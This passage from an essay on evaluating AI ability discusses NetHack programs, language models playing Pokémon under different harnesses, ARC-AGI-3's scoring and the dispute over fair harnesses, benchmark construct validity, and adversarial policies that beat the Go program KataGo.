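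No program came close to winning a game, so the ranking came down to median score. The top three programs were all hand-written. The winner, AutoAscend, had a median of about 5,300 points, nearly three times that of RAPH, the best entry in the category for neural networks. RAPH used its network only for fighting and relied on hand-written rules for eating, exploring and managing items. *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (2023) reports a larger gap, with hand-written programs scoring more than four times as high as neural ones, perhaps because it doesn't count hybrids like RAPH as neural.

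By human standards, AutoAscend was barely past the beginner stage, which NetHack players put at under 2,000 points. Winning human games average 6.98 million points, but a player can win with as few as 12,200, so the score is a loose measure of progress. Some entrants took advantage of this by keeping weak characters on the top level, away from dangerous monsters. This protected their median score but made winning impossible, and many of the characters starved.

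### How AutoAscend played

AutoAscend's developers described its design and made its code free to download, as michal_sypetkowski (2022) announced in *The 1st place (3/4 tracks) solution source code*. One part of the program tracks the state of the game, including levels the character has left, what lies on each square and what the character is carrying. The other part chooses among strategies such as exploring, fighting and emergency healing. A more urgent strategy can interrupt a less urgent one, much as in Halo 2, so the character stops exploring to fight a monster and stops fighting to heal if it is badly hurt.

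In a fight, the program chooses among 34 actions. It can move, strike, shoot or zap a wand in any of eight directions (32 actions), wait, or write "Elbereth" on the floor, a word that scares off many monsters. A hand-written formula scores each action, and the program takes the one with the highest score. The damage calculations come from NetHack's own code and a fan wiki.

They wrote three rules for food. The character eats fresh, safe corpses until it is full. If there are none and it is hungry, it eats the rations it has collected. If it is fainting, it prays, but never within 500 turns of its last prayer. Under other rules, the character guesses what an item is from its price in a shop, dips a long sword into a fountain to try to get Excalibur, and does not hit a monster called a floating eye.

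Players worked out these facts over decades, and AutoAscend's programmers put them into code, much as Evans did with his puzzle-solver ANALOGY. AutoAscend played thousands of dungeons that nobody had seen, so its ability is not confined to particular ones. But it could not have discovered any of the rules, and it would not detect a change in them. If someone altered NetHack so that prayer killed the character, AutoAscend would keep praying until its programmers edited the code.

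People helped the neural programs too. Kakao Brain, whose entry is the best described of the purely trained ones, trained separate networks for the difficult characters and rewarded the Wizard for killing with spells. Each network still had to learn how to play from 10 billion steps of practice. The entry's score, while lower than AutoAscend's, is better evidence of an ability to learn, though not to learn quickly, which Chollet's definition requires. *NetHack is Hard to Hack* later trained networks to imitate AutoAscend, using games it had played. The networks improved but remained well behind it.

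### Language models in NetHack

A language model's training data may already cover floating eyes and Excalibur, but the model has to apply that information over thousands of moves. Researchers still measure its results by partial progress, not wins. The usual measure, from the BALROG benchmark, converts the dungeon level and experience level a character reaches into a progress score based on human games. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (September 2026) uses this score for language models that receive the game as sentences and a text map.

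Harnesses vary widely in how much they help the model. *PRO-LONG* (2026) compares three on NetHack. BALROG's harness shows the model its last 16 observations and has no tools. Glyphbox, which was built for NetHack, has commands for finding a path and exploring automatically, and a place for notes. The third is a general coding agent with a log of the game, and adding the log improved its results significantly. A model that reaches level 10 with Glyphbox has therefore had more help than one that gets there with BALROG's harness.

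### What the Pokémon harnesses supplied

In early 2025, two livestreams made Pokémon a popular test of language models. David Hershey of Anthropic ran one in which Claude played Pokémon Red. Joel Zhang, a software engineer with no connection to Google, ran the other, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro played the nearly identical Pokémon Blue. In both games, the player walks through towns and caves, trains creatures to fight, wins eight badges and takes on the champion.

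At one point in 2025, Gemini had taken about 68,000 actions and Claude about 215,000, and Gemini was further ahead. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokemon* explains why this did not settle which model was better. The two harnesses differed in almost every part:

| Part of the harness | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Data from the game's memory | Position, team, badges and money | Position, team, map details and the type of each square |
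| Map | None | A text map that filled in as Gemini explored |
| Finding a route | An automatic navigation tool | A second copy of Gemini, with a prompt about finding paths |
| Puzzles | No special helper | A copy of Gemini with a prompt about pushing boulders |
| Criticism | A second copy of Claude, later removed | A second copy of Gemini, every 25 turns |
| Human changes | Mostly between runs | During the first run, then none |

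Gemini had more help than Claude in some respects, but less with navigation. Claude's navigation tool worked out routes automatically, while Gemini had to find them itself by simulating a search step by step. Zhang wrote in *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025) that he had ruled out giving Gemini an outside walkthrough, but he thought a map was fair because people build one in their heads as they play.

Still, Zhang could see where Gemini was failing and add what it needed. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on the model, says that Gemini had solved two of the four boulder puzzles near the end of the game without help and was making slow progress on the others when Zhang added the boulder helper. The helper's prompt explained how the boulders moved and what a solution should look like. Zhang also once told Gemini to talk to a certain character twice to get a key, which he described as his only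 specific hint.

Gemini finished the game on 2 May 2025, after 813 hours. In a second run, with the harness unchanged throughout and no further intervention, it finished in 406.5 hours. The second run answers the objection that Zhang rescued the model along the way, but it doesn't show how much the finished harness helped, because the run also used a newer version of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Zhang removed all the images for a while, leaving only text, and Gemini played about as well as before. It had hardly been using the screen. The harness was reading the game's memory and turning it into words, so a viewer who watched Gemini walk through a door would have been wrong to conclude that it saw the door.

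### Finishing with less help

Claude took another year to beat the game. Claude Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road, the last cave before the champion, in about 30,000 steps and then stayed there for months. It had to push boulders onto floor switches but seemed unable to see the switches. *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* treats this as a failure of vision, but a commenter who had followed the run disagreed. The model had sometimes described the switch as an odd-looking square and then dismissed it as decoration, which suggests that it could see the switch but didn't understand its purpose.

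Opus 4.7 got through and finished the game in May 2026. Hershey had given it tools for zooming in and saving screenshots, but the model could see the switches without zooming. He had also by then removed the critic and several hints that earlier models had relied on. Nobody has run the older models in the new harness, so we still can't fully separate the model's effect from the harness's.

Zhang also gave Gemini less help over time. By about March 2026, Gemini had finished Pokémon Blue without the text map, the path-finding and boulder prompts, or the data on which squares it could walk on, though it could still write its own programs to find routes.

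In June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* announced that Fable 5 had finished Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Red, using only screenshots, with no map, navigation tool or data from the game's memory. By the end of July, GPT-5.6 Sol had also finished FireRed with a vision-only harness, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

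This was a rapid change. In March 2026, *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) had reported that the best models made almost no progress in another game, Pokémon Emerald, without a harness. They wandered, repeated actions that had failed and got stuck in conversations. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol needed far less help, though a harness still had to send them screenshots and press the buttons.

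Step counts are a poor way to compare these runs. TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time* reported that GPT-5 needed 6,470 steps, compared with 18,184 for an earlier OpenAI model, o3. A step is usually one decision by the model, which may include several button presses. The harness determines how many presses are allowed per step. Opus 4.7 could queue longer sequences than earlier Claude models, so it might have needed fewer steps even if it had pressed more buttons.

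### The walkthrough inside the model

Anthropic did not publish Fable 5's harness or say how many steps or attempts the model needed. The blogger qingze built and published a similar harness, described in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*. Each turn, the model saw one screenshot and its own notes, and it could only press buttons or rewrite the notes. Every 20 turns, it also summarised what had happened. Fable 5 won the first badge after 1,785 turns, which cost $65.40. It averaged 3.3 presses each time it used the buttons, so the same play would have taken nearly 6,000 steps in a harness that allowed one press per step.

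qingze then read the model's reasoning. Soon after the start, Fable 5 had written in its notes that it must go to Viridian City, collect an item called Oak's Parcel and take it to Professor Oak. The game did not mention the parcel for another 141 turns. qingze's prompt had told the model not to rely on what it remembered about Pokémon, and the game was in Chinese, but the model still used the English names from the original.

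People wrote this walkthrough, and the model had evidently absorbed it from the web, since no harness contained it. A person who knew the game would use such knowledge too, so it counts towards skill at FireRed, but it is little evidence of how the model would do in an unfamiliar game. As a rough check, qingze put Fable 5 in the same harness with Pokémon Crystal, which the model seemed to remember less well. In 763 turns, with several restarts, it never got past the first route.

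One short session can't show that memory made the difference, because that route may have been harder to cross. Gemini 3 Pro did finish Crystal in Zhang's harness, though with more help than qingze gave. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ended. The model could not have read a walkthrough, but it could have read a great deal about the first Slay the Spire.

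### Dividing the credit

An evaluator can start by keeping the harness the same and changing the model. In a race through Pokémon Crystal, Gemini 3 Pro won all 16 badges and finished the game, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had won four with the same harness, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with “Operation Zombie Phoenix”*. The harness alone cannot explain that gap, but it may suit one model better than another, since developers often tune a harness to the model they started with.

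Karten and colleagues did something similar with five models in the opening part of Emerald. Gemini 3 Flash took about 2 hours 24 minutes on average, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 took between 6 hours 25 minutes and 20 hours 45 minutes. The game kept running while the models generated their responses, which favoured fast models. Gemini 3 Pro needed fewer actions but more time than Gemini 3 Flash.

Running the same model in different harnesses shows what the harness adds. In Pokémon Emerald, models that did well in the harness built for Pokémon lost track of their progress in general coding harnesses such as Claude Code. Much smaller changes can also matter. OpenAI tripled a model's score on ARC-AGI-3 by changing two memory settings.

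The two comparisons work best together. Karten and colleagues also had language models fight Pokémon battles against one another, and they tried three small models in two harnesses. The older one, PokéChamp, combines the model with a search through possible moves. The figures are each player's expected win rate against a random opponent from the group:

| Model | PokéAgent harness | PokéChamp harness |
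|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 13% | 42% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 25% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33% | 41% |

The smallest model scored 42% with PokéChamp, the same score the far larger Kimi K2.5 got in the other harness. Someone who saw only the scores would have thought the two models equally good at Pokémon.

The table also shows why there is no single correct way to divide the credit. The best Gemma result is 34 points above the worst. If we change the harness first, it accounts for 29 of those points and the larger model for 5. If we change the model first, it accounts for 12 and the harness for 22. Averaging the two orders gives 25.5 points to the harness and 8.5 to the model. But the average doesn't show that the choice of model mattered less with a good harness, so it is better to publish all four scores.

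A third check is to replace the model with a simple script that has the same tools. In NetHack, a script could use Glyphbox's commands to explore each level, attack whatever it met and take the stairs down. If the script got nearly as deep as the language model, the commands would account for most of the result, whereas a much deeper run by the model would suggest that its decisions mattered. AutoAscend is a more demanding comparison, because it shows how far a program can get with rules people wrote from their own knowledge of the game.

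It also matters who wrote the script. Heatz, the team that won the Emerald contest, had a language model divide the route into parts and write a small program for each. The team trained neural networks to imitate those programs, then improved the networks with reinforcement learning. The networks finished in 40 minutes 13 seconds. The best entry in which a language model played the game itself took 1 hour 29 minutes, and an average person took 1 hour 22 minutes.

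People wrote all of AutoAscend, but a language model wrote most of Heatz's first draft, and Gemini wrote its own route-finding programs in its later run. An evaluator who counted every script as outside help would underrate both models, so the record of a run should include who wrote each tool and whether they wrote it before or after seeing the model get stuck.

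## ARC-AGI-3, a test made of games no one has seen

Fable 5 had information about Oak's Parcel before it came up in Pokémon, and Zhang gave Gemini a boulder helper after watching it struggle. Evaluators can prevent much of this prior knowledge and tailored help by using new games and keeping them secret. The General Video Game AI competition (GVGAI) began testing programs on unseen games in 2014. In its original contest, programs could use a simulator to see what a move would do before making it. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, has no simulator, so players must press a button to find out what it does.

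François Chollet and Mike Knoop started the foundation as a nonprofit in 2024. Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, so the foundation's test measures how much experience a player needs to learn a game.

### The games and the people who tried them

Designers made each game by hand and gave players no instructions, rules or stated goals, according to ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Each turn, the player presses one of up to five keys, undoes the last move or clicks on a cell. Nothing changes between turns. The games have codes instead of names because a name might give players a clue. In cd82, for example, one key rotates a container and another dips it in paint. The player has to discover what the keys do and that the aim is to reproduce a pattern shown in the corner of the screen.

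The foundation's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), explains how the designers tried to make prior knowledge useless. The games rely only on ideas that nearly everyone has, such as that objects persist, things fall and bounce, and some things pursue goals. They contain no letters or numbers, and green does not mean "go". Each game also has to differ from existing video games and from the other games in the test. The designers considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions put together.

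There are 135 games in three sets. Anyone can play the 25 public ones. ARC Prize uses 55 "semi-private" games to test commercial models and keeps another 55 fully private for its competition. The first 55 are only semi-private because they have to pass through the model developers' computers during testing. ARC Prize requires the developers to agree not to keep the data, but accepts that some of it may leak over time.

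Secrecy matters because a system can get a perfect score on the public games without learning anything. The foundation published a program that does this by replaying moves recorded from human players, a version of Block's table machine small enough to build.

To find out how hard the games were for people, the foundation paid members of the public to try them at a test centre in San Francisco. 486 people tried 414 candidate games, with no training and only one attempt at each. Ten people tried each game, and a game could enter the test if at least two of them finished it. The launch announcement's claim that "Humans score 100%" therefore means that each game can be solved by some people, not that a typical person can solve them all.

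### How the score works

The score compares the number of actions an AI needs with a human baseline. For each level, the foundation ranks the people who finished it by how many actions they took, and uses the person in the middle. If that person took h actions and the AI takes a, then

level score = (h / a)²

with a cap on the credit for beating the baseline. Suppose the baseline is 20 actions. An AI that takes 25 gets (20/25)², or 64%, and one that takes 40 gets 25%. ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the baseline, which here is 100 actions. Finishing at that point would earn only 4%.

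Later levels count for more, because they combine what the earlier ones taught. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5, for a total of 15. Suppose an AI matches the baseline on the first two levels, scores 64% on the third and 25% on the fourth, and fails the fifth. Its score for the game is

(1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.64 + 4 × 0.25) / 15 ≈ 39%

although it finished four levels out of five. The final result is the average over all the games.

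Squaring makes the score drop quickly for anyone who is a little slow. A person who finished every level with 1.5 times the baseline number of actions would score 44%. OpenAI estimated from the foundation's records of the public games that the average human tester scored 48%. A model with that score would have done about as well as a typical tester, but a reader who had heard that humans score 100% would probably think it was half as good as a person.

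Under these rules, only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking does not lower a player's score. The score therefore measures how much a player has to try out before it understands a game, and does not measure time or money.

### The first four months

At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the models on the semi-private games (0.50%), followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.40%), GPT-5.4 (0.20%) and Grok 4.20 (0.10%). The foundation gave them all the same short prompt, which began "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." and included an instruction to reply with an action.

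The next models did no better. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, from May, examines 160 recorded attempts to find out why. In the game cd82, Opus identified within six moves that one key rotated the container and another dipped it, but it never combined the two actions to paint the pattern. GPT-5.5 kept mistaking games for familiar ones. It played one as Breakout, although the player was supposed to combine keys.

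In another game, Opus finished the first level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that clicking teleported its character. The level was easy enough that the mistake didn't matter, but the second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, and Opus kept clicking on targets. Someone who had seen only the first level would have thought Opus understood the game.

Opus 4.8 then set a new record of 1.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. These were all official scores, measured with the foundation's own harness.

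### What GPT-5.6 Sol could not remember

Sol's score puzzled OpenAI because the model had finished Pokémon FireRed and solved old problems in mathematics. In the recordings, its researchers saw Sol thinking for a long time about each move and making no progress. They concluded that much of the trouble came from the harness.

Sol reasons privately before it replies, and the harness deleted this reasoning after every move. The conversation still contained Sol's earlier moves and brief notes on them, but not the plans behind them, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A picture of the board has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell, the conversation could hold about 42 pictures at most. Some levels take people around 50 actions, so Sol could lose the record of a level's beginning before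 reaching its end.

OpenAI changed two settings. One let Sol keep its private reasoning from move to move. The other, called compaction, had it summarise a long history instead of losing the start of it. With both changes, Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

The official 7.8% came from the semi-private games and the 38.3% came from different ones, so the settings did not raise Sol's score from 7.8% to 38.3%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* made a similar mistake when it compared the 38.3% with Opus 5's official 30.2%. If the new settings had multiplied Sol's official score by the same factor as its score on the other games, it would have been about 22%, still below Opus 5. Nobody published a test of the new settings on the semi-private games, so the real figure could have been higher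 or lower.

It isn't clear whether the public or the semi-private games are easier. The technical paper calls the semi-private games significantly harder, and Sol and Opus 4.8 both did worse on them. But ARC Prize's current testing policy describes the public games as harder. Scores from the two sets are therefore hard to compare.

### GPT-6 Astra and the models after it

In September the foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games with two harnesses. The standard harness gives every company's models the same simple interface, and a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The other, which the foundation calls the Provider Adapter, uses the developer's own features for managing memory. For Astra, these were the same two that OpenAI had tried with Sol. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and cost for each amount of reasoning (costs are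 rounded to the nearest $100):

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider's harness | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
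| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

With the standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with a little. Perhaps a model that cannot reason privately puts more of its thinking into its notes, which this harness keeps. The difference may also be partly luck, because the foundation's policy is to run each test once. In the bottom row, where reasoning was switched off, the provider's harness presumably had little private reasoning to save, yet the score still rose from 35.2% to 96.7%. Most of that gain probably came from how the harness handled a long history.

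With the provider's harness and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This is good evidence that it was learning the rules, because a program that tried everything until something worked could not usually finish in half as many moves as a person. An early entry, StochasticGoose, played somewhat like that, by predicting which actions would change the picture. It won a preview contest in 2025 with a score of 12.58%.

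Astra's notes support the same conclusion. In a game with extending coloured parts, Astra invented a shorthand in which "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" meant lengthening the part with colour 8 and then shortening the part with colour 10. It also recorded each control's location and effect. In a separate run with a harness that let it write programs, it built a route-finder for a maze game, then added code for fighting guards and predicting patrols. The foundation treats that run as a result for the model and its tools together, because the people it tested had neither a programming tool nor paper for notes.

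The best run cost about $342 for each of the 55 games, while the foundation paid its human testers around $13 per game they tried, before bonuses.

OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score", and people widely shared this figure next to Sol's 7.8%. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that the two scores came from different harnesses. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%, which is still an eightfold increase in two months.

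The headline on Constantin's article goes too far the other way. Sol had also played with its reasoning kept and its history summarised, and it scored 38.3% on the public games. Astra scored 99.9% on the semi-private games, but Sol had done worse on those than on the public ones, so the different set of games can hardly explain the gap. The model therefore made a large difference too, as it did in the Pokémon battles where Karten and colleagues varied both the model and the setup.

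Other companies caught up during the autumn. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46% in October, and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and GPT-6.2 at 100.00% in November. The list does not label the harness. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, a report on the results that the foundation released on 4 December, gives the scores with the standard harness for three of these models:

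| Model | Standard harness | Higher listed score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Faisal confirms that the higher scores of GPT-6.2 Astra and Argon came from a provider's harness. Fable's presumably did too. The order of the models depends on the column. GPT-6.2 Astra comes first with its own company's memory features, but Fable 5.2 comes first when every model has only its notes. The higher scores are also now so close to the maximum that they barely separate the models.

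In the December results, Tufa Labs won the foundation's competition with 72.56%. Teams in the competition build their own systems and are ranked on the fully private games. They had to publish their solutions, which ran without an internet connection and so could not use Astra or Fable. Halfway through the year, Tufa Labs was leading with Qwen 3.6 27B, a fairly small open model. But the teams built these systems for ARC-AGI-3, so the winning score also reflects their preparation and shouldn't be ranked with the commercial models' scores.

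### Which harness is fair?

In March the foundation initially argued that a future general intelligence would not need outside help made for a particular task, and that the test should not measure the human intelligence that went into a harness. It would therefore publish official scores only for models run in its own minimal set-up. People who wanted to build better harnesses could report their own scores on a separate list.

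Researchers had built harnesses while looking at three of the public games, and the foundation then tried them on the rest. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The foundation took this as proof that such harnesses don't carry over to unfamiliar games. But neither game was among the three the researchers had worked from, so the Duke harness appears to have carried over at least once. It let the model write code to search a record of its earlier moves, which could be useful in almost any game.

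OpenAI argued that every test result depends on the settings, prompt and harness as well as the model, even when the harness is plain. Its models are trained to keep their reasoning as they work, and they do so in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. OpenAI recommended comparing models with those same settings because that is how customers use them. The recommendation obviously suits OpenAI, but that doesn't affect whether the argument is sound.

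ARC Prize replied that a standard set-up without any company's special settings made the comparison fair. But the same interface may not affect every model equally. If everyone in an exam has to hand in their rough paper after each question, the rule is much harder on people who do their working on paper. The models also may not have had the same interface. The Decoder reported a dispute over whether the foundation had tested Sol through an older type of connection, without features that Anthropic's models already had.

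Chollet proposed instead to rule out any harness made for the test or containing knowledge of its format. He would allow general settings that a company did not develop for ARC-AGI-3 and that all its paying users can switch on. Companies would then use different settings, which he admitted might make comparisons uneven, but he could accept this "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported". The foundation adopted much the same view in September and now publishes scores for both harnesses. It still thinks that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games with the standard one.

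This seems right for the question the test was meant to answer. The people in San Francisco did not forget their plans after every move, so a model that keeps its reasoning is closer to their situation than one that loses it. The standard harness measures something narrower but also worth knowing, which is how well a model can manage if it has to write down everything it will need. Notes also have the advantage that outsiders can read them, while the reasoning that the provider's harness carries forward is hidden even from the foundation.

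### Knowledge of the game and memory

Chollet's line is easy to apply at the extremes. The program that replays human moves contains the answers, and Zhang's boulder helper explained one kind of puzzle. Keeping a model's reasoning, however, gives it only what it had already worked out itself, and would help as much with a long programming job or a tax return as with a game.

Some entries fall in between, such as Reki, which came second in the competition's mid-year round. According to ARC Prize's description, it kept a running memory that it refreshed about every ten steps, which is a general technique. It also had a rule that, when the model had no better option, it should click on small shapes in rare colours, because these tend to be buttons. The rule isn't specific to any one game, but it relies on somebody having noticed what buttons look like in ARC-AGI-3, and it wouldn't help with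 an unrelated task such as filling in a tax return.

An evaluator could therefore ask whether a piece of help would be useful in an unrelated task, and whether its author wrote it before seeing the test. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes a system that would do well on both counts. It lets a model store memories, write reusable skills and revise its own prompt. Karten had already used it for Pokémon, where it began with no memories and no tools written for the game, so any information it later held about a game had to come from the model or from playing.

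Written knowledge does not always help either. Tufa Labs found that its hand-made tools held its model back, and that the model did better when it could improvise. The third-placed entry included a system for generating several possible moves and choosing between them, but the best-scoring run had all of it switched off. In that work, results on the public games were also a poor guide to results on the hidden ones.

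A rule about harnesses also can't exclude knowledge that a model gains during training. The foundation thinks this happened with its earlier tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, which consist of puzzles on coloured grids. It gives the grids to models as numbers. While solving one, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches the test's colour code, although the prompt didn't mention the code or name the test. A developer could generate huge numbers of similar puzzles and train a model on them, and the secret puzzles would then be new to the model but similar to ones it had trained on.

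For ARC-AGI-3, the designers responded by giving the secret games mostly different rules from the public ones. This makes practice on imitations less useful, but a model could still learn from it what such games are generally like. Outsiders can't easily check how much a commercial model has practiced this way. If Astra practiced a lot, its results would show broad skill at small puzzle games more than an ability to learn anything new.

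### What the scores support

Even so, several models can now work out the rules and aim of a game that nobody has explained to them, and do it in fewer actions than most of the people who tried. The foundation considers this real progress towards generality. It had expected AI to keep needing more actions than people, even after it could solve the games. But it found that models that understood a game at all usually played it about as efficiently as people.

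The foundation does not consider Astra a general intelligence, and had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence. The games are small, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and each level has a definite end, conditions that are rare outside games. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about AI, called the result impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), but thought the key question was how robust the ability is. He expected many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. The foundation is already working on ARC-AGI-4. Faisal reports that it is due in early 2027 and will test whether a system can come up with new ideas.

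The early scores misled people in the opposite direction because, as with Tale-Spin, the system could do more than an observer could see. When Sol scored 7.8%, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called the figure "scandalous" for a model so good at mathematics and programming. Three weeks later the same model nearly tripled its score on the public games when it had access to its earlier reasoning, so it would have been wrong to conclude from the first score that such models could not learn anything unfamiliar.

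The foundation's study of GPT-5.5 may contain the same mistake. It found that the model often named the right idea, failed to commit to it, and went back to guessing that the game was Tetris, Frogger or Pong. The foundation attributed this to the model, but any player that lost its reasoning after each move would probably do the same. The recordings came from a special mode that encouraged the model to describe its thinking, so forgetting may not explain all of it. Forgetting also doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 stuck to its wrong theories for whole levels. Nobody has published scores for these models with better memory, so we can't tell how much ability the near-zero results concealed.

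The same doubt applies to some recent scores. The foundation lists Grok 4.7 at 10.05% and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small at 2.55%, although Inkling scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2. These models may be poor at learning new games, but without knowing which harness they used, we can't assume that 2.55% reflects what Inkling could do if it kept its reasoning.

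## How an evaluator can test a claim of general ability

Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 support a claim about learning small games, but people usually want to know something broader, such as whether a model can reason or whether a company can rely on it for office work. An evaluator can test a broader claim by stating exactly what it means, listing what help the system had, varying the task, searching for failures, reading the transcripts and, where possible, examining the system's internals.

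### Stating the claim

Psychologists faced this problem long before AI researchers did. Nobody can observe intelligence or anxiety directly, so psychologists infer them from tests. They therefore have to ask about a test's construct validity, which is how far its scores are evidence of what they want to measure.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) checked how well the makers of language-model benchmarks deal with construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences by keyword, which left 2,189, and used a language model to narrow those to 522. A team of 29 experts reviewed the 522 and kept 445, each of which introduced a benchmark.

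Most of the papers (78%) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of the definitions concerned contested ideas such as harmlessness. Only 53% gave evidence that the benchmark measured the intended ability, 32% compared models with people, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty. These percentages are rough, because two reviewers of the same paper often classified it differently (their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The sample includes only papers from 2024 or earlier and omits tests that companies published outside conferences.

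Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, a generally valid test of school mathematics. Calling it a test of logical reasoning is harder to justify, since a model also needs reading comprehension and arithmetic to solve the problems. Another of their examples is AIME, a mathematics exam that bans calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on it doesn't predict how well the model would handle larger numbers.

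Before a test, an evaluator should write down which tasks a claim covers, under what conditions, and what result would refute it. Otherwise it is easy to explain away a failure afterwards, as Wehbe's facilitator did with the evidence that his labels were wrong. "The model can reason" is too vague to test. A better claim is that the model can solve school word problems of up to eight steps, whatever names, numbers and wording they contain. If the model solved a problem but failed when somebody added an irrelevant sentence, that would count against the claim.

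### Listing what the system had

Next, the evaluator lists everything else that could have affected the score. The system may have practised on the test questions, or had tools, instructions, hand-written rules, extra time or repeated attempts. If it had a lot of tools, the evaluator can give the same tools to a simple script to see how much of the score comes from the tools alone.

The test may also require things that the claim doesn't cover. Bean and colleagues found that about a fifth of the benchmarks they reviewed required answers in a particular format, which can lower a model's score even when its answer is otherwise correct. They suggest testing the format separately and letting the model try again.

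A test's answer key is sometimes wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examines 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, and reports that the official answers to 16 of them were incorrect or made no physical sense. A perfect physicist could therefore have scored as little as 84% on these questions.

### Varying the task

A system that can do something in general should still be able to do it when unimportant details change. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) tested this with 544 questions that most people find easy. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

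The questions come in 136 families of four. Each family has one original question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). On the strictest measure, a model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on all four attempts at each, for a total of 16 correct answers.

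The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on single attempts but averaged 85.8% on the strict measure. Given four attempts, all five could solve every family at least once, so they had the ability but did not use it every time.

If a model made mistakes at random on 3% of attempts, it would get all 16 answers right in only 61% of families (0.97^16). The real figure was much higher, so the mistakes must have been concentrated in certain families. A company can deal with random mistakes by asking several times and taking the most common answer, but that won't help with a question the model usually gets wrong.

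Errors of visual perception made up 73% of wrong answers across the models. These errors included misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%), according to Rojas (2026) in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*. Extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text.

These scores don't show how often models fail at easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four attempts.

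An evaluator who writes variations of a question should include some that change the correct answer. ELIZA consistently replied "Really, everybody" regardless of what the user said about everybody. A model that gives the same answer to every version of a question may likewise be ignoring the part that changed.

### Searching for failures

A tester's variations may all miss a program's weak spot. A more aggressive approach is to train a second program to find it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) did this to KataGo in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo is the strongest publicly available program for Go, and plays far better than any person. Go is a board game in which players surround territory and capture each other's stones by enclosing them.

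KataGo learned by playing against itself. The attacking program instead played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's neural network to predict replies, but it had no access to the network's internal settings. It started against early, weaker versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

The first attacker won because KataGo, when it played without looking ahead, passed too early and lost on points. Wang and colleagues blocked this trick with a hand-written rule and trained the attacker again. This time it learned to get KataGo to build a ring of stones and then captured the whole ring.

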